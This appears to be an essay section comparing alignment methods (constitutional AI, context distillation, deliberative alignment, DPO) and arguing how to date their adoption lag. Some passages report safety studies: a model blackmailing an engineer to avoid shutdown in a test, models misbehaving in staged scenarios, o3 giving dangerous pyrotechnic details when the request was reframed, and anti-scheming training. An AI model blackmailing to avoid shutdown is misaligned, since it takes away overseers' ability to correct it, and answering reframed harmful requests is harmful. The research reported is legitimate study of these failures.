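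OpenAI had already taken Barak's position in its announcement, where it claimed that no earlier method had both taught a model the wording of its safety rules and trained it to reason about those rules when answering. Alexander's view was closer to Chan's. He summed up the method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought" and considered it a straightforward but good extension of existing technology.

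| Element | Constitutional AI, 2022 | Deliberative alignment, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges harm | AI, using one principle at a time | AI, using the rules for the prompt's category |
| How the judgement is stored | Preference model trained on AI comparisons | Judge model that can read the rules |
| How the model is optimised | Supervised tuning on revised answers, then reinforcement learning | Supervised tuning on reasoning and answers, then reinforcement learning |
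| What the model is shown | Principles while writing revisions, then only prompts | Rules while writing examples, then only prompts, but the examples it learns from cite the rules |

Barak's premise is correct for the 2022 method. The finished assistant learned about harm only from revised answers and scores, so it could learn to act as the principles required without ever seeing them.

OpenAI slightly overstated the difference when it wrote that earlier methods use specifications only to generate training labels. In constitutional AI, the principles also shape the revised answers that the model learns to imitate. But those answers don't normally recite the principles, so Barak's conclusion still holds.

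The two methods also treat reasoning differently, although the difference in procedure is smaller than it sounds. A critique in constitutional AI is reasoning about a written principle, but Anthropic deleted the critiques before training, whereas OpenAI trains on the reasoning. If Anthropic had fine-tuned on each critique followed by the revised answer, the result would have been quite close to deliberative alignment.

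Chan's case is stronger on who judges. In both methods, people write a standard and an AI applies it, without human labels of harm. But OpenAI's judge differs from Anthropic's because it has the full rules for the category rather than one principle. It is closer to the rubric classifiers that OpenAI had already used to train GPT-4 than to anything in the constitutional AI paper.

Barak is right that the model learns something new, and Chan is right that the supervision comes from the same source. Whether the difference is "fundamental" depends on what constitutional AI's core is. Bai and colleagues explained the name by saying that a list of principles was the only human oversight, meaning oversight of harm. Withholding the principles from the finished assistant was a by-product of how they built the training data, and they didn't present it as a feature. By their account, deliberative alignment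 keeps the core and adds to it.

Barak could answer that the two methods work differently, the same objection that counted against treating DPO as a version of RLHF. Constitutional AI trains habits, so the model needn't remember any rule, whereas deliberative alignment relies on the model recalling the rule when it answers. The objection is serious, but DPO removed two of RLHF's four elements, while deliberative alignment keeps constitutional AI's written rules, AI judge, supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, and its main change is an addition.

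### Context distillation as a second parent

Guan and colleagues credited a different source for the fine-tuning stage. They built their dataset with context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with the prompt.

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the technique in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021). They had a long prompt made of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It improved the model's behaviour but took up room in every conversation, so they trained the model to do without it. For a single user request, the loss is in essence

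$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_0(y\mid c,x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\right)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0(y\mid c,x)}\left[\log p_0(y\mid c,x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt to be distilled, $x$ is the user's request and $y$ is the model's output. The original model is $p_0$ and the model in training is $p_\theta$. The first logarithm doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training can lower the loss only by making the prompted model's outputs more likely when the prompt is absent. This amounts to sampling outputs from the prompted model, deleting the prompt and fine-tuning on the requests and outputs.

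OpenAI's fine-tuning stage uses the same procedure. The safety specification serves as $c$, and $y$ includes the chain of thought as well as the answer. The main addition is the judge's filter, which lets the trained model do better than the prompted one. Suppose a model handles borderline requests correctly 60% of the time unaided and 90% of the time with the rules in its prompt. Plain context distillation trains the model to match the 90%. If the judge removes four in five of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, about 98% of the remaining examples are right.

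Snell, Klein and Zhong extended the technique to instructions and written reasoning in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). Their prompted model worked through a problem on a scratchpad before answering, but they trained it to produce only the final answer. A few months later, Anthropic similarly left its critiques out of what it trained its model to produce.

In a forum discussion, the commenter williawa interpreted deliberative alignment as context distillation followed by reinforcement learning and considered the filter optional. In williawa's experiments, the unfiltered chains of thought mentioned the relevant rules 80–90% of the time, and so did a model trained on them. The filter mattered more when a model trained on single exchanges was tested on longer conversations. The model mentioned the rules in only about half of the relevant conversations if its training data was unfiltered,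 compared with about 90% if the data was filtered. These are one person's informal figures, but they suggest that the filter makes the method more reliable but isn't essential to it.

OpenAI's claim to be first joins two things, teaching the model the text of the rules and training it to deliberate over them. The training technique, context distillation, was already three years old. But its earlier users wanted to transfer a prompt's effect and didn't need the model to repeat the prompt's wording. By keeping reasoning that cites the specification, OpenAI taught the model the content of the rules as well as the behaviour. It would be reasonable to call that combination new.

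*Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), by a second group working on a similar idea, first appeared on 28 November, 22 days before OpenAI's paper. It used prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make ordinary models think slowly about safety. The group later described its work as a complement to OpenAI's, which assumes a model that can already reason. It does not claim to have been the first to teach a model the text of its rules, and o1-preview had been on sale since September.

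Context distillation also weakens the case that deliberative alignment came from constitutional AI. Anthropic's supervised stage, which trains on revised answers with the principles removed, is context distillation with extra steps. Two methods that build on the same earlier technique will look alike even if neither comes from the other. OpenAI's announcement mentions constitutional AI only as a contrast, and the company already had a precedent for the AI judge in GPT-4's rubrics. Its researchers clearly knew Anthropic's method, but there is little evidence about how much they took from it.

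### Whether the reasoning does the work

Barak's argument matters most if learning the rules changes what the model does. A model could learn to recite a policy and still answer as it would have anyway.

Under deliberative alignment, the rules a model has memorised can't help if nothing in the request prompts it to recall them. One of OpenAI's own examples shows this limit. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, which OpenAI had trained with deliberative alignment, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It cited the policy on weapons and refused when the wording sounded suspicious, but gave a full answer when the request sounded like an engineering exercise. The published extract of its reasoning for the full answer doesn't mention the policy.

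Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested the method on open models. Seven reasoning models, given safety policies in their prompts, wrote training examples for six ordinary models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The trained models picked up the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers, usually with reasoning attached.

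To find out where the unsafe answers came from, Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each harmful prompt. In many cases where a single attempt had produced an unsafe answer, more than half of the eight were safe, so the model's failures were inconsistent. They then compared the trained model's internal state at the end of each answer with that of the same model before safety training. The two states were more similar for unsafe answers. Choosing the answer whose state was least similar to the earlier model's cut successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning.

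This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn to reason about safety rules while keeping some of its old behaviour. It's weaker evidence about o1, because OpenAI used the same reasoning model to write the examples and to learn from them, while Pathmanathan and Huang taught small models that hadn't been reasoning models before. A bigger teacher also didn't reliably produce a safer student, so it's hard to extrapolate from their results to a large company's system.

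Other work questions whether the text of the rules is what helps. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that long lists of explicit rules led models to match requests against the list. The models became less willing to help with harmless prompts and remained vulnerable to dangerous ones that the list didn't cover. The paper instead uses reinforcement learning to train models on their own reasoning about varied cases, which made them safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

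The paper calls this method "case-augmented deliberative alignment", even though the method no longer uses a fixed specification to filter the training data. The paper evidently treats reasoning as the core of deliberative alignment. Barak emphasized knowing the principles in his reply to Chan, so people who use the name already disagree about what it covers.

*Refuse without Refusal* provides similar evidence for ordinary answers. It splits each refusal in a training set into a stock phrase, such as "I can't help with that", and an explanation. Models trained on the explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe. Present evidence supports training on reasons more strongly than teaching a fixed text.

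### The verdict for each parent

If deliberative alignment is a new method, its lag is negative, because OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 in early December, before publishing the method on 20 December. If it is a version of constitutional AI, the lag is about 21 months to o1-preview and just under 24 to o1. The lag to o1-preview is about 33 months if it is counted from the first paper on context distillation.

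| Reading | Constitutional AI, 2022 | Context distillation, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | No |
| Core-element | Yes, with an added element | Yes, for the fine-tuning stage |
| Purpose | Yes | Partly |

Under the strict reading, deliberative alignment adopts neither constitutional AI nor context distillation, because OpenAI dropped Anthropic's critiques and revisions and added reinforcement learning to context distillation. Under the purpose reading, deliberative alignment shares constitutional AI's aim of getting a model to follow written standards without human labels of harm, but it shares context distillation's aim only in the first stage.

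The core-element verdict for constitutional AI concerns resemblance, and there is much less evidence that constitutional AI influenced deliberative alignment. Anyone recording how long Anthropic's paper took to affect OpenAI's products should probably enter "unknown". The link to context distillation is better documented because Guan and colleagues named it as the technique they used, but context distillation covers only part of their method.

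OpenAI's naming doesn't give a consistent rule for what counts as deliberative alignment. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety evaluation group, kept the name in 2025 when they trained versions of o3 and o4-mini on rules against covert actions, as described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*. For GPT-5, however, OpenAI used a new name, safe-completions, for a method that keeps most of the pipeline and changes the reward.

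Yuan and colleagues still put the specification in the prompt, record the reasoning, remove the specification and fine-tune. In the reinforcement learning stage they score each answer for helpfulness, $h$, and safety, $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiply the two:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

A very helpful answer that breaks the rules badly might score $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. A refusal that includes an explanation and a safe alternative might score $0.5\times1=0.5$. The old reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. In a controlled comparison, the new reward made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and no less safe when it was plainly malicious.

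Under the core-element reading, GPT-5 would count as an adoption of deliberative alignment because the model still learns the rules and reasons about them. Yuan and colleagues wrote that their training builds on deliberative alignment. If adoptions were identified by name, GPT-5 would be left out and the anti-scheming experiment, a research project on modified models, would be included.

### Anthropic's constitution in 2026

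Anthropic has done the reverse by keeping an old name while changing the method. In January 2026 it replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put its length at over 35,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* traces its current training back to constitutional AI but says the approach has "evolved significantly".

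According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic now first trains Claude on AI-written documents about the constitution and stories in which AI characters behave well. It then fine-tunes the model on good answers to hard questions, and finishes with reinforcement learning in a wide range of settings. The company has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

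The documents are meant to teach the model what the constitution contains. Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned the content better from documents than from the same information rewritten as chats. In one test, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted that situation.

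They also compared ways of producing example answers. In staged situations that tempted it to misbehave, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations only reduced this to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about ethics and be open about uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The new examples contained more reasoning about values, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

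Adding instructions and then removing them is context distillation, and it's also how OpenAI builds its data. But Anthropic ran these experiments with Claude's extended thinking turned off, so the reasons were in the answer the user sees, whereas OpenAI trains a chain of thought that comes before the answer.

Another dataset more closely resembles the 2022 method, particularly its revision step. In it, users ask for advice about an ethical dilemma, and Claude drafts a reply and then rewrites it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The rewriting was the most important step in the process, since the misbehaviour rate was 19 times as high without it.

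Barak objected in 2024 that a model trained with constitutional AI doesn't know the principles when it answers. That was true of the published method, but recent Claude models know their principles, at least well enough to repeat them. Willison recounts how Richard Weiss got the newly released Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that wasn't in its prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who was lead author on the 2021 context distillation paper, confirmed that the company had used the document in training.

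A model that knows the constitution doesn't necessarily act on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test. But the models, even Opus 4.5, still described Claude's beliefs differently from their own.

Barak returned to the comparison in *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026). OpenAI's published document, the Model Spec, consists mainly of rules, while Anthropic's puts more weight on character. Barak prefers rules, partly because people can debate them, decide on them and record the changes. But he also attributes the contrast partly to which documents each company chooses to publish, and less to how each trains its models. When he gave ChatGPT and Claude the same prompts in a lecture, their answers were more alike than different.

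Barak argued in 2024 that OpenAI's method is new because its model knows the rules. To be consistent, anyone who agrees should also treat Anthropic's current training as a new method, since Claude now learns the text of its principles, even though Anthropic still uses the word "constitution". Anyone who sides with Chan can count both companies' methods as versions of constitutional AI.

If the current training is a new method, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and published Kutasov and colleagues' account on 8 May 2026, so the lag from publication to adoption is negative, as it was for OpenAI. If it is still constitutional AI, Opus 4.5 is only a later use of a method that Anthropic had adopted in 2023. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models still don't fully fit it.

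## Arguments for crediting the parent and for dating the variant

People who agree on every detail of how Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 can still count its adoption lag from different dates, because they disagree about what a lag should measure. There is a serious argument for each view.

### The case for starting at the parent

The argument for parent dating has three premises:

1. The variant depended on the parent proposal. Without it, the developer would not have had the variant when it did.
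2. Changing a method is a normal part of adopting it.
3. If a company adopts an idea in a changed form, the wait for that idea began when the idea became public.

It follows that the lag should run from the parent.

Much evidence shows that adopters change what they adopt, which Rogers called re-invention. In *Innovation and Diffusion*, the economist Bronwyn Hall (2004) gives the example of hybrid corn in the American Midwest. Farmers in different areas started planting it at different times, depending on how quickly suppliers had adapted the seed to local conditions. A farmer who planted the local variety still counts as having adopted hybrid corn. Hall notes that some writers call adoption itself innovation, because every adopter develops the invention for its own use.

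The objection is that some changes do more than adapt a method. In *Technical Change and Capital Formation*, the economic historian Abbott Payson Usher distinguished acts of insight from acts of skill, the novelty that engineers produce in their ordinary work. Replacing TRPO with PPO was an act of skill. Noticing that the hard-to-compute sum $Z(x)$ cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, which made DPO possible, looks much more like an act of insight, and the people who noticed it did more than adopt RLHF.

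Someone who credits the parent method can reply that insight usually builds on something that already exists. According to *The structure of invention* (2007), Usher's theory drew on experiments in which chimpanzees trying to reach some fruit suddenly saw that they could use a stick lying nearby. The insight was real, but it wouldn't have helped without the stick. DPO can likewise contain a real discovery and still depend on RLHF. I think this reply works, but it only shows that the variant had a parent, and doesn't settle which date to count from.

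The claim about when the wait began has a different problem, which is that deliberative alignment needs a reasoning model. OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Much of the 21 months between the constitutional AI paper and that release may therefore have been a wait for reasoning models, during which no developer was neglecting written principles. Time spent waiting for another invention still counts towards how long the idea took to have an effect, but it doesn't show that developers were slow.

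### Resemblance and dependence

The premise that the variant depended on its parent is the hardest to establish. Anyone can check whether two methods are similar by comparing their descriptions, but dependence is a historical claim that the variant would have appeared later, or not at all, if nobody had published the parent.

Resemblance and derivation can each occur without the other. DPO and SLiC-HF look very similar, but they came out days apart and neither seems to have come from the other. RLHF depends on the Bradley–Terry model but looks nothing like the 1952 statistics paper that introduced it.

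A formal derivation, like that of DPO from the RLHF objective, is the best evidence of dependence in the three cases. It isn't conclusive, because people sometimes find a method one way and justify it another. Zhao and colleagues reached a similar loss without the derivation, so it wasn't the only way to get there. But they tested their loss on comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected for RLHF, so their work also depended on RLHF, through its data.

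Citations vary a lot in what they show. Guan and colleagues named context distillation as a technique they had used, whereas OpenAI mentioned constitutional AI only as a contrast, which shows little more than that the company knew about it.

The difference comes down to how likely each kind of citation would be if there were no dependence. Suppose 95% of papers that depend on a well-known earlier method mention it, but so do 80% of papers in the same field that don't. Someone who starts at 50% should move only to about 54% on seeing a mention:

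$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.80}\approx0.54$$

If 60% of dependent papers and 5% of independent ones name the earlier method as a technique they used, the same calculation gives about 92%. These percentages are invented, but the gap between a mention and a stated use is probably large in practice.

Shared authors are also weak evidence on their own. They show that someone on the new project knew the old one well, but they often don't show which candidate is the parent, as in the case of Dario Amodei and constitutional AI.

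| Variant and possible parent | Best evidence | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT and RLHF | Shared authors, who called it a direct application | Strong evidence |
| DPO and RLHF | Derivation from the RLHF objective | Strong evidence |
| Constitutional AI and RLHF | Training starts from an RLHF model and reuses most of the procedure | Strong evidence |
| Constitutional AI and iterated amplification | Citation as background, one shared author | Weak evidence |
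| Deliberative alignment and context distillation | OpenAI named it as the technique | Strong evidence, for the fine-tuning stage |
| Deliberative alignment and constitutional AI | Mention as a contrast | Unknown |

Similar work by other people is the most useful clue to whether the variant would have appeared anyway. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits two groups with independently introducing reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. *Don't Command, Cultivate* likewise appeared shortly before OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment. When several groups reach an idea at about the same time, removing one of their papers would probably delay it very little. But they could all still depend on an older paper they had read.

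A variant's dependence on its parent is therefore the amount of delay the parent prevented. Suppose a company releases a variant 24 months after the parent proposal, and would have needed 30 months without it. The parent brought the release forward by six months. The adoption lag is still 24 months, so a lag counted from the parent does not measure how much the parent mattered.

### RLHF has parents too

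If a method should be dated from the work it depended on, it's hard to see why RLHF should be dated from 2017. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone published in 2009, a person rewards an agent as it acts. The system treats each reward as a sample of the action's long-run value, the total reward the agent could expect if it took that action and then behaved as well as possible. The preference-based methods of 2011 replaced numerical rewards with judgements such as "this behaviour is better than that one". Kaufmann and colleagues point out that Christiano and colleagues used the older name, preference-based reinforcement learning, in 2017. The term RLHF only came into use around 2021.

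A rule that credits every necessary ancestor has no obvious way to exclude the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh the probability of a good or evil as well as its size. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) starts with that book. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick were looking for assumptions that RLHF had inherited, such as that preferences can be measured, and weren't trying to date anyone's adoption of RLHF.

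| Ancestor | Date | What RLHF has in common with it | Years to November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based reinforcement learning | 2011 | Comparisons in place of numerical rewards | 11 |
| TAMER | 2009 | Human judgements of an agent's behaviour | 13 |
| Bellman equation | 1957 | A way to calculate long-run reward | 65 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 1952 | A link between scores and choices | 70 |
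| *Port-Royal Logic* | 1662 | Weighing outcomes by their probability | 360 |

The number of ancestors also grows with each generation traced back. *The structure of invention* describes theories in which new technologies are combinations of existing ones. If new technologies do arise this way, each has at least two parents, and a method could have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ancestors ten generations back. The theory has ancestors too, since Thurston made the point about combinations in 1889 and Schumpeter in 1911, before anyone had developed it into a theory of invention.

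The natural reply to the regress is to stop at the first proposal that contains the whole core. This excludes the Bradley–Terry model, which has no agent to train, and TAMER, in which people reward actions rather than compare them. Preference-based reinforcement learning is harder to exclude. Kaufmann and colleagues found that some researchers use the term only for methods that learn behaviour directly from preferences, while others, including Christiano and colleagues, also use it for methods that learn a reward first. The rule therefore ends the regress somewhere between 2011 and 2017, depending on how one reads the early work.

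Most people date RLHF to 2017 because Christiano and colleagues made the older approach work on much harder tasks. That's a good reason, but it assumes that an improved variant can have its own starting date.

This history also gives DPO a second possible parent. Methods for learning behaviour directly from preferences, without a reward model, existed long before 2023, though Kaufmann and colleagues say hardly anyone used them until interest revived with language models. They describe this approach as RLHF without reward learning, so DPO is a kind of RLHF in their usage. DPO belongs with the older direct methods if classified by resemblance, but with the 2019 version of RLHF if classified by derivation.

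### How small changes add up

Many modest changes can together produce a method quite different from the original. The table below compares four methods on seven elements, using the published versions and only the harmlessness part of constitutional AI.

| Element | RLHF, 2017 | InstructGPT | Constitutional AI | Deliberative alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judge particular outputs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
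| The judge compares outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward model learns from the comparisons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The method trains a language model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised tuning comes first | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model learns the text of the rules | No | No | No | Yes |

InstructGPT matches the 2017 method on five of the seven elements. Constitutional AI matches InstructGPT on six, and deliberative alignment matches constitutional AI on four. But deliberative alignment matches the 2017 method on only one, reinforcement learning, which is much older than either. The count depends on which elements go in the table, and with a different list the first and last methods could share two or three. It would be hard to find a reasonable list on which they look like the same method.

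Ouyang and colleagues defended the first of the three links, Bai and colleagues the second, and Chan the third. If a version of a version counted as a version of the original, o1-preview would be an adoption of the 2017 method with a lag of 87 months, a conclusion nobody in the dispute argued for.

One could block the conclusion by rejecting a link. "Reward models trained on AI judgements" does this by classifying the AI-labelled part of constitutional AI as something other than RLHF. But rejecting one link doesn't solve the general problem, because people can always divide a large change into smaller ones. Lambert and colleagues describe such a series within language models alone. In 2019, people chose among four outputs at a time. Later work on summaries used pairs, and the general question-answering models that followed were mainly the result of increasing model size and collecting more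 human data.

The better solution is to compare every variant directly with the original. Patent courts likewise compare a product with the patent's claims, not with the last product found to infringe. Someone deciding whether deliberative alignment is a version of the 2017 method should compare those two and ignore the steps between them.

A defender of the parent might answer that dependence passes down the chain even when resemblance fades. It can, but the evidence gets weaker with each link. Suppose InstructGPT depended on the 2017 paper with a probability of 95%, constitutional AI depended on InstructGPT's kind of training with 90%, and deliberative alignment depended on constitutional AI with 30%. If these are independent, the chance that the whole chain holds is

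$$0.95\times0.90\times0.30\approx0.26$$

This covers only one route of influence. OpenAI had years of its own experience with RLHF, so deliberative alignment may well draw on the 2017 work independently of Anthropic's paper.

### The case for starting at the variant

The argument for variant dating also has three premises:

1. Companies adopt a version that works.
2. The parent proposal often doesn't work for them as published.
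3. A wait for a method can begin only once there is something worth adopting.

On this argument, the lag should run from the publication of the version that the company used.

Its best-known support comes from the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's *Factors affecting the diffusion of technology* (1972). Inventions often seem to spread very slowly, and Rosenberg argued that this is partly because the first versions are poor. Later improvements supply much of what makes an invention worth having. A historian who measures the delay from the first version will blame users for ignoring something they had good reason to ignore.

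As Hall explains, many people who studied the spread of innovations had assumed that neither the new technology nor the old one changes while the new one spreads. Rosenberg rejected both assumptions. The new technology improves as users gain experience with it, and the old one often also improves in response to the competition. Sailing ships, for example, became much more productive during the nineteenth century, which gave shipowners less reason to replace them.

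Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, give a more recent example. Britain put the Comet I, a commercial jet, into service before the United States had one. American jets soon won anyway because large performance improvements became available shortly after the Comet appeared. Boeing's 707 outsold its American rival, partly because Boeing was quick to correct its early mistakes about size and range. An airline that skipped the Comet and bought the 707 was waiting for a better jet, so describing it as slow to accept jets would be misleading.

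RLHF fits this pattern fairly well. A product team with a language model had little to adopt until researchers adapted the 2017 method to text in 2019 and 2020.

Waiting can also be sensible when a method already works to some extent. Hall describes the adopter's choice as one between adopting now and adopting later, since much of the cost comes at the start and the adopter can't get it back. Suppose a method is worth 10 units a month to a company and costs 60 to install, and a version worth 20 a month will arrive in three months at the same cost. Over a year, the options are:

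- Adopt now and keep the first version: $12\times10-60=60$.
- Adopt now and switch after three months: $3\times10+9\times20-120=90$.
- Wait for the better version: $9\times20-60=120$.

The company does best by waiting. Dating from the parent gives it a lag of three months, even though it made no mistake and wasted no time, while dating from the variant gives it a lag of zero.

### Cutting methods too finely

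The problem with this argument is that almost every release uses a new version of a method. Meta changed DPO before training Llama 3 and described the changes in the paper on the finished models. If those changes made a new method, its adoption lag is about zero. The same is true for any company that adjusts a method and then releases a model trained with it.

The effect is easy to calculate. RLHF took 65 months to get from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT. If $n$ improvements had arrived at even intervals and each had restarted the clock, the measured lag would have been

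$$\frac{65}{n+1}\text{ months}$$

The result is 13 months with four improvements, five months with 12, and one month with 64. The history is the same in each case, and only the number of changes someone chose to count differs.

There is also usually no natural place to stop counting. Kline and Rosenberg emphasise that much technological innovation consists of very small changes, such as a harder metal in a machine or a better order of operations in a factory. Electric power generation had one of the fastest rates of productivity growth in the twentieth century without any sudden major change in the product or process, so no single version can be dated as the one that worked.

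The same problem arises on a smaller scale with DPO. By Rosenberg's reasoning, DPO should perhaps be dated from the autumn of 2023, when somebody found a learning rate low enough for it to work well. The lag between DPO and Zephyr would then shrink from five months to almost nothing.

A defender of variant dating can reply that only a change to a method's core should give it a new date. The learning rate is not part of DPO's core, so a version that changes it keeps the date of May 2023. Dropping the reward model did change the core of RLHF, so DPO gets its own date. I find this convincing, but it means that variant dating needs a list of core elements to keep minor changes from getting new dates, just as parent dating needs one to avoid going back to 1662.

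The premise that a wait can't begin until there is something worth adopting also hides neglect. Suppose a promising idea sits unused for five years because nobody will pay for one year of engineering. Somebody finally does the work and publishes the variant, and a company ships it a month later. Variant dating gives a lag of one month, which leaves out the five years the idea sat unused.

The best answer is to record both periods. If $L$ is the lag from the parent, it splits into

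$$L=D+U$$

where $D$ is the development time from the parent to the variant and $U$ is the uptake time from the variant to its deployment. The economist Zvi Griliches did something similar in the 1957 study of hybrid corn on which Hall draws. Griliches explained the date when an area began to plant the corn by how soon suppliers had adapted the seed, and explained how fast it then spread mainly by profits and scale. A single figure for each area would have mixed up the work of the seed suppliers with the choices of the farmers.

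### How patents credit both inventors

Under patent law, an original invention and a later one that builds on it can each have a patent with its own date. A patent lets its holder stop other people from using an invention, but it doesn't give the holder permission to use it. Suppose one inventor patents a chair and another later patents a rocking chair. Neither can sell rocking chairs without a licence from the other.

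If alignment methods worked this way, OpenAI could have held a patent on teaching a model the text of its rules and still have needed a licence from Anthropic to use an AI judge with written principles. Chan and Barak could then both have been right, since Chan was talking about the licence and Barak about the new patent.

Courts still have to decide how far an early patent reaches. *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope* describes a dispute over a protein that helps blood clot. One inventor had purified it from human blood and patented the product. Another then made the same protein with recombinant DNA, an entirely different technique, and a court ruled that this infringed the patent. (The court later held the patent invalid for a separate reason: it didn't disclose the best way of carrying out the invention.) The infringement ruling makes some sense for a protein, which is the same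 however people make it, but it's a poor model for alignment methods, where the invention is the way of making the product.

Patent law also has a limit for each of the two problems above. An improvement that would be obvious to a skilled person can't get a patent, so people can't claim every small adjustment as new. Patents also expire, in the United States generally 20 years after filing, so inventors don't owe licence fees for every earlier invention they build on. Research has no examiner to judge obviousness, and credit for an idea never expires. If credit did expire after 20 years, the Bradley–Terry model would have dropped out of RLHF's ancestry long before ChatGPT, although TAMER and the preference-based methods of 2011 would have remained.

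A record can credit the parent method and still date the variant separately. For example, it can credit RLHF as the parent of DPO, give DPO its own date of May 2023, and list Zephyr as DPO's first well-known deployment.

One objection is that readers will treat a date as a form of credit anyway. A company that counts from its own variant looks quick, while the inventors of a parent method may prefer a rule that gives them more adoptions. Showing both dates makes either bias easier to spot, but it doesn't help someone who wants an average lag. An average needs one starting date for each release, and the choice of date depends on what the average is for.

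### Matching the rule to the question

Suppose that in March 2026 a university group publishes a way to train a model to find the weakest step in its own answers. Human experts check the model's criticisms, the group trains a reward model on their verdicts, and the model is then trained by reinforcement learning to write criticisms that the reward model scores highly. In January 2027 another group publishes a variant that replaces the experts with an AI judge, and describes the first paper as its starting point. A company releases a model trained with the variant in May 2027, and nobody has deployed the original.

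| Question | Clock starts | What counts | Answer in May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will developers use this proposal as written? | March 2026 | The original, with its human experts | More than 14 months |
| When will they use anything derived from it? | March 2026 | Any method that depended on it | 14 months |
| How fast do they absorb finished methods? | January 2027 | The variant | 4 months |

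Whether a method was used as written matters to anyone who relies on a particular element of it. Suppose the university group's argument for safety is that human experts will catch criticisms that sound good but are wrong. A release with an AI judge gives that argument no support, and counting it as an adoption would make people think that experts were checking the model when they weren't. A strict reading is right to exclude this release, though it would be too severe if it also excluded one that only changed the learning rate.

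Proposals that nobody has used yet should stay in the data for this question. Suppose developers adopt two out of ten proposals as written after six months, and still haven't adopted the other eight after three years. The average lag for the two adopted proposals is six months, but the lag for the other eight is already at least six times as long. The imagined proposal can be entered as "more than 14 months". Leaving out such entries would make developers look much faster than they are.

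A researcher or funder deciding whether to back early work will usually care about anything derived from it. Vladimir_Nesov addresses this question in arguing that an unfinished agenda can still be useful if an AI system later turns it into something practical. Parent dating is the right choice here, but it requires evidence that the later work depended on the parent. If the company in the example had worked out the variant without either paper, its release would belong to a different line of work, however similar the methods were.

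A broad definition of "derived" also tends to shorten the measured lag, because only one descendant has to reach a product. Suppose each variant has an independent 10% chance of reaching a product within a year. The chance that at least one of $n$ variants does so is $1-0.9^n$, which is 10% for one variant, 41% for five and 65% for ten. A popular idea can therefore have a short lag even if most attempts to use it fail.

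How quickly developers adopt finished methods is closest to what johnswentworth was estimating with the 18-month figure. Dating from the variant is the right way to measure this, as long as people define "finished" before they look at the releases. One workable rule is to start at the first paper that successfully tests the method on the kind of model companies sell. If they instead start from whichever version a company used, the lag will come out short whatever the company did.

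Releases that came before the paper, such as o1-preview, don't belong in this measurement. Averaging their negative lags with the lags for outside methods would make companies seem quicker to adopt other people's work than they are.

Using the answer to one question for another can cause large mistakes. Suppose someone has a rough new idea in December 2026 and expects it to follow the same path as the imagined proposal. If they used the four-month figure, they would expect it in a product by April 2027, but they should expect it in February 2028, because somebody still has to spend ten months making the idea work.

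## How the counting rule changes the measured lag

A variant is often proposed years after its parent, so the choice of starting date can decide whether adoption looks fast or slow. Variant dating counts only the uptake time $U$, while parent dating adds the gap between the two proposals, $D$, to give the full lag, $L=D+U$. The added gap is the same however quickly the company adopted the variant. The DPO paper came out 71 months after the 2017 RLHF paper, so dating DPO from 2017 adds 71 months to its lag, whether the release is Zephyr or Llama 3.

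### Four methods, several answers

The table below dates adoption from the first general release by a large developer of a model trained with each method. For RLHF, this is November 2022, because the models OpenAI was serving in January 2022 had not been trained with reinforcement learning. For DPO, it is April 2024, when Meta released the first Llama 3 models, three months before its paper on them. For deliberative alignment, it is the release of o1-preview. The reasons for these dates are in "What adoption lag is and why variants complicate it" and the sections on the three variants.

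| Method | Proposal | Deployment | Months from own proposal | Months from nearest parent | Months from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | November 2022 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023 | 3 | 69 | 69 |
| DPO | May 2023 | April 2024 | 11 | 82 | 82 |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | September 2024 | −3 | 21 | 87 |
| Median | | | 7 | 67 | 75.5 |

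The nearest parent is the 2017 method for constitutional AI and DPO, and constitutional AI for deliberative alignment.

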